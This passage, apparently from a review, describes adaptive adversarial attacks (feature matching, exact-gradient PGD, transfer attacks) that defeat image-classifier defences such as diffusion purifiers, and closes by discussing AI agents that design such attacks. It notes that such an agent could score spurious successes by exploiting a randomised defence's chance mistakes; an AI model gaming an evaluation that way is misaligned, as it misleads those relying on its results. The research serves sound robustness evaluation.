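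Tramèr and colleagues next compared the four terms of the score and found that only the label loss differed much between classes. Suppose the label loss favours "7" over "1" by 6, while the other three terms together add a random amount of around 5 in either direction. Much of what an attack on the total score optimises is then random variation unrelated to the class. They attacked the label loss alone and averaged over 100 draws instead of ten. This simple change to PGD brought accuracy below 5%.

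The detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues tried to evade it by attacking its statistic directly, but this was slow and didn't work. Feature matching did. They took a clean picture x′ from another class and minimised

‖ Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x′) ‖²

where Φ stands for the VGG features. The attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture.

On MNIST, where it doesn't use VGG features, each adversarial example fooled the classifier on 90% of random draws. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random draws, which doesn't change the classifier's accuracy, their attack succeeded every time.

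This result is stronger evidence about one classifier than about generative classification in general. The reconstruction error is supposed to measure how well a class explains the picture, but it hardly affected the answer, and in practice the classifier relied on its label decoder. Deep CAMA has no label decoder, so an attacker would have to change how probable the picture is under each class. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their attacks work on other generative classifiers.

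CausalDiff is more like Li and colleagues' classifier in this respect, because it uses an ordinary classifier to predict the label from S, the factors that cause the label. An attacker could try feature matching on S, by altering a picture of a truck so that the factors CausalDiff infers from it match those of a ship. The VGG features in Zhao and colleagues' hybrid are also an obvious target for this attack, though the hybrid's generative part takes the original picture as input too. Zhao and colleagues did not try feature matching, although it had defeated their baseline four years earlier.

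### What happened to the other twelve defences

The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues got past came from leading machine-learning conferences, and none was causal. In all but one case the designers acknowledged that the attack worked. These are three of the results for CIFAR-10, at budgets of about 8/255:

| Defence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a discontinuous activation function | 50.0% | 0.16% |
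| Ensemble of networks with error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Training loss based on distances to fixed class centres | 24% | under 0.5% |

Tramèr and colleagues didn't choose the thirteen defences at random, but they didn't choose them for being weak either. If the thirteen were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that at least 79% of all such defences would fail in the same way. Nearly all of the thirteen had come with what their designers called an adaptive evaluation. So when only its designers have tested a causal defence with an adaptive attack, we should start by assuming that a better attack exists.

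This applies less to CausalAdv and the other methods that only add a term to adversarial training, because their causal training objectives produce an ordinary network. The first defence in the table also included adversarial training, but its activation function made the network's output jump after tiny changes to the input, which made its gradients useless.

One of the thirteen, a detector called *The Odds are Odd*, is directly relevant to CausAdv. CausAdv flags a picture if removing the network's filters affects its answer unusually, while *The Odds are Odd* adds noise to the picture and checks whether the class scores change unusually. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks, and they had even tested it against PGD with EOT.

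That attack accounted for the noise but still pushed the network towards an abnormally confident answer, which the detector flagged. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attacked picture's class scores match those of an ordinary picture from another class, and averaged this objective over the noise. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged none of the attacked pictures. CausAdv looks vulnerable to the same approach. Matching another picture's scores is harder on adversarially trained networks, so a detector might work better on those.

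*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) reports an outside test of another defence, random noise inside a network, using two image networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The noise improved accuracy under FGSM and ten-step PGD, but when the attack averaged its gradients with EOT, the networks with noise did worse than the same networks without it. Hua and colleagues' causal bottleneck also adds noise to a network's features, and its designers report no EOT test. The causal bottleneck is trained differently from the networks in the 2022 test, so it might retain some of its gain under EOT, but plain PGD can't show whether it does.

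Tests by outsiders can also be too weak. Zimmermann and colleagues applied their check to the stronger attacks that outsiders had used to re-evaluate defences. In four cases, the new attack did better than the original but still failed the check. The accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on a defence's robust accuracy, whether outsiders or the designers run the test.

### Exact gradients against diffusion purification

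Of the defences that outside researchers have tested thoroughly, diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure are the most similar to CausalDiff. Computing a gradient through DiffPure's many small steps normally requires keeping every intermediate result in memory. DiffPure's designers instead used the adjoint method, which needs little memory but is inexact.

In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) compute the gradients exactly. Their program saves the picture and the random noise at each step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time and multiplying the gradients together. Memory use does not grow with the number of steps, but the attack takes about twice as long.

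Du and colleagues lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 42.75%, compared with a published 70.64%, using Auto-PGD with exact gradients and 20 random draws per step. They tested 510 CIFAR-10 images, so the sampling error is about two percentage points.

They also ran BPDA against the same purifiers. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 20 draws per attack step in both columns:

| Purifier | BPDA | PGD with exact gradients |
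|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Purifier based on DDPM, another diffusion model | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based model | 49.80% | 6.08% |

The comparison is well controlled because each row uses the same purifier, classifier and images. BPDA's substitute gradient alone makes DiffPure look twice as robust.

The DiffPure figure also agrees with earlier work. Lee and Kim had measured 46.84% with nearly full gradients, and Du and colleagues got 45.69% when they judged each attacked picture by a single purification instead of an average over 50. The two groups used different programs, so their agreement makes an error in either attack less likely.

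The test of the energy-based purifier wasn't independent, since Hill also helped design the original version in *Stochastic Security*. Designers rarely publish a result like this about their own work. The version in the table has a smoother activation function than the original so that exact gradients could be used, but the two versions scored similarly under BPDA.

Du and colleagues also found an error in the opposite direction, which understated DiffPure's accuracy. An earlier attack, DiffAttack, had apparently reduced that accuracy to 46.88%. When they ran DiffAttack themselves and averaged the results for its perturbations over 50 fresh purifications, accuracy was 61.57%. Much of the gap probably arises because a single unlucky purification was counted as a successful attack, a problem AutoAttack shares.

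### What this means for CausalDiff

Given DiffPure's collapse, CausalDiff's 88.48% under BPDA with EOT is almost no evidence of robustness. Its 83.01% under AutoAttack is harder to dismiss, because that attack already used gradients through the whole procedure. However, the attack apparently did not average over random draws, and DiffPure's results don't show how much that would matter. A better attack might reduce CausalDiff's accuracy by a few points or eliminate most of its lead.

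No outside group seems to have published an adaptive test of CausalDiff, although its designers have released the code. Memory limits should no longer prevent such a test, since Du and colleagues' method would work on any sequence of differentiable steps.

### Attacks built on a different purifier

An attacker may not need gradients from the target. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked a stand-in, a light diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, and then tested the resulting pictures, unchanged, on eight other purifiers. They attacked 500 ImageNet pictures using PGD with five random draws per step and a budget of 4/255. The attack took 2.3 minutes per picture.

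The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, or 79.5% excluding the one classifier that had no purifier. Against the five diffusion purifiers alone, it averaged 72.6%, ranging from 58.0% to 91.2%. DiffPure was one of the more resistant, at 63.6%, but ordinary PGD on the classifier had fooled DiffPure only 6.0% of the time.

The attacker had a large advantage because every purifier sat in front of the same ResNet-50 classifier, whose weights the attacker knew. Wang and colleagues argue that the shared classifier can't explain the result by itself. When they built the attack on a simple blurring filter in front of the same classifier, it fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. The attack therefore has to be built to survive diffusion purification, and an attack built on one diffusion purifier seems to carry over to others.

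Wang and colleagues also found a direct reason for BPDA's failure when they compared clean pictures before and after purification. Blurring and JPEG compression left the pictures nearly unchanged, but diffusion purifiers made large, structured changes. Treating a diffusion purifier as if it did nothing is therefore a bad approximation even for clean pictures. BPDA with EOT, using this approximation, fooled DiffPure only 15.8% of the time.

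Wang and colleagues did not test CausalDiff. It doesn't pass its purified picture to an ordinary ResNet-50, and its inference of S might stop some attacks that get through the purification. A test based on their method would need little computing time. An evaluator could put the three-step purifier in front of CausalDiff's own encoder and classifier, which have 0% accuracy under AutoAttack on their own, and build adversarial examples against that combination. Running these examples through the complete system would show how much the slower steps add to its robustness.

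Adversarial examples transfer much less often between adversarially trained networks. Among four such networks, PGD examples made on one fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average. Networks trained with causal objectives such as CausalAdv or HICAT belong to this group, so an attacker without access to the weights would probably find them harder to fool than a purifier.

### Purifiers that kept some accuracy

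Not every purifier has failed completely. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested image compression as a defence, in which a picture is compressed and reconstructed before it reaches the classifier. Some compression models reconstruct pictures as faithfully as possible, while others generate plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, so that the result looks like a real photograph.

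Räber and colleagues designed several attacks for these models. In one, they trained a separate network to imitate the compressor and used its gradients in place of the compressor's own. Another ignored the classifier and tried to make the reconstruction as distorted as possible. The following are ImageNet accuracies for a ResNet-50 at 8/255, under the most effective attack for each model:

| Compression model | Less realistic version | More realistic version |
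|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.24% | – |
| Hyperprior and HiFiC | 0.02% | 6.65% |
| MRIC | 12.20% | 21.10% |
| CRDR | 8.60% | 21.18% |

Realism helped in every comparison. Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking doesn't explain the benefit. These compressors aren't random, so attacks on them don't need expectation over transformation (EOT). However, the attacks normally ran for only ten steps, and the researchers tried only PGD on MRIC. Longer attacks might lower the figures.

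Even so, 21% is well above zero, which fits one part of CausalDiff's design, since both methods try to replace an attacked picture with a natural-looking one. Räber and colleagues explain the benefit without reference to causality. They argue that realistic pictures resemble the classifier's training data and that invented detail can cover up the perturbation. If they are right, CausalDiff could be protected by a good generative model even if it didn't separate causal from non-causal factors.

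They also criticise Lee and Kim, who broke DiffPure and then proposed an improved purifier. Lee and Kim tested it with the attack that had beaten DiffPure but did not design a new attack for it, so it still needs outside tests, like any other defence.

How much the attacker knows can matter more than the choice of defence. Lin and colleagues put a diffusion purifier in front of an AI agent that chooses products on a web page. Against attackers who knew the agent's model but not the purifier, the agent kept 85.0% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best simple transformation with a similar effect on clean accuracy. They also describe an earlier test on the same kind of agent, in which JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but the rate rose to 53.3% once the attacker took the compression into account.

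### Whether a program can design the attack

Adaptive tests are scarce partly because they take expert time. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could automate them, because no single strategy beat all thirteen defences they tested. That doesn't rule out a system that reads each defence's code and designs a new attack for it, and AI agents that could do this kind of work weren't available in 2020.

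Some of the work looks suitable for such agents. Tramèr and colleagues needed only standard tools once they had chosen the right target, and code was available for every defence. When a defence isn't random, it is also easy to check whether an attack succeeded by running the classifier on the altered picture and measuring how much the picture was changed.

Choosing the target is harder. Tramèr and colleagues tried several attacks on Li and colleagues' classifier that failed before they found the one term that mattered. They also overlooked the simplest attack, matching the VGG features, until a more complicated version had worked. An agent would also have to learn from failed attempts, though it could make many more of them.

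For randomised defences such as CiiV and CausalDiff, an evaluator should test the agent's final images on fresh random draws, as Du and colleagues did with DiffAttack. Otherwise the agent could succeed just by waiting for the defence to make a chance mistake.
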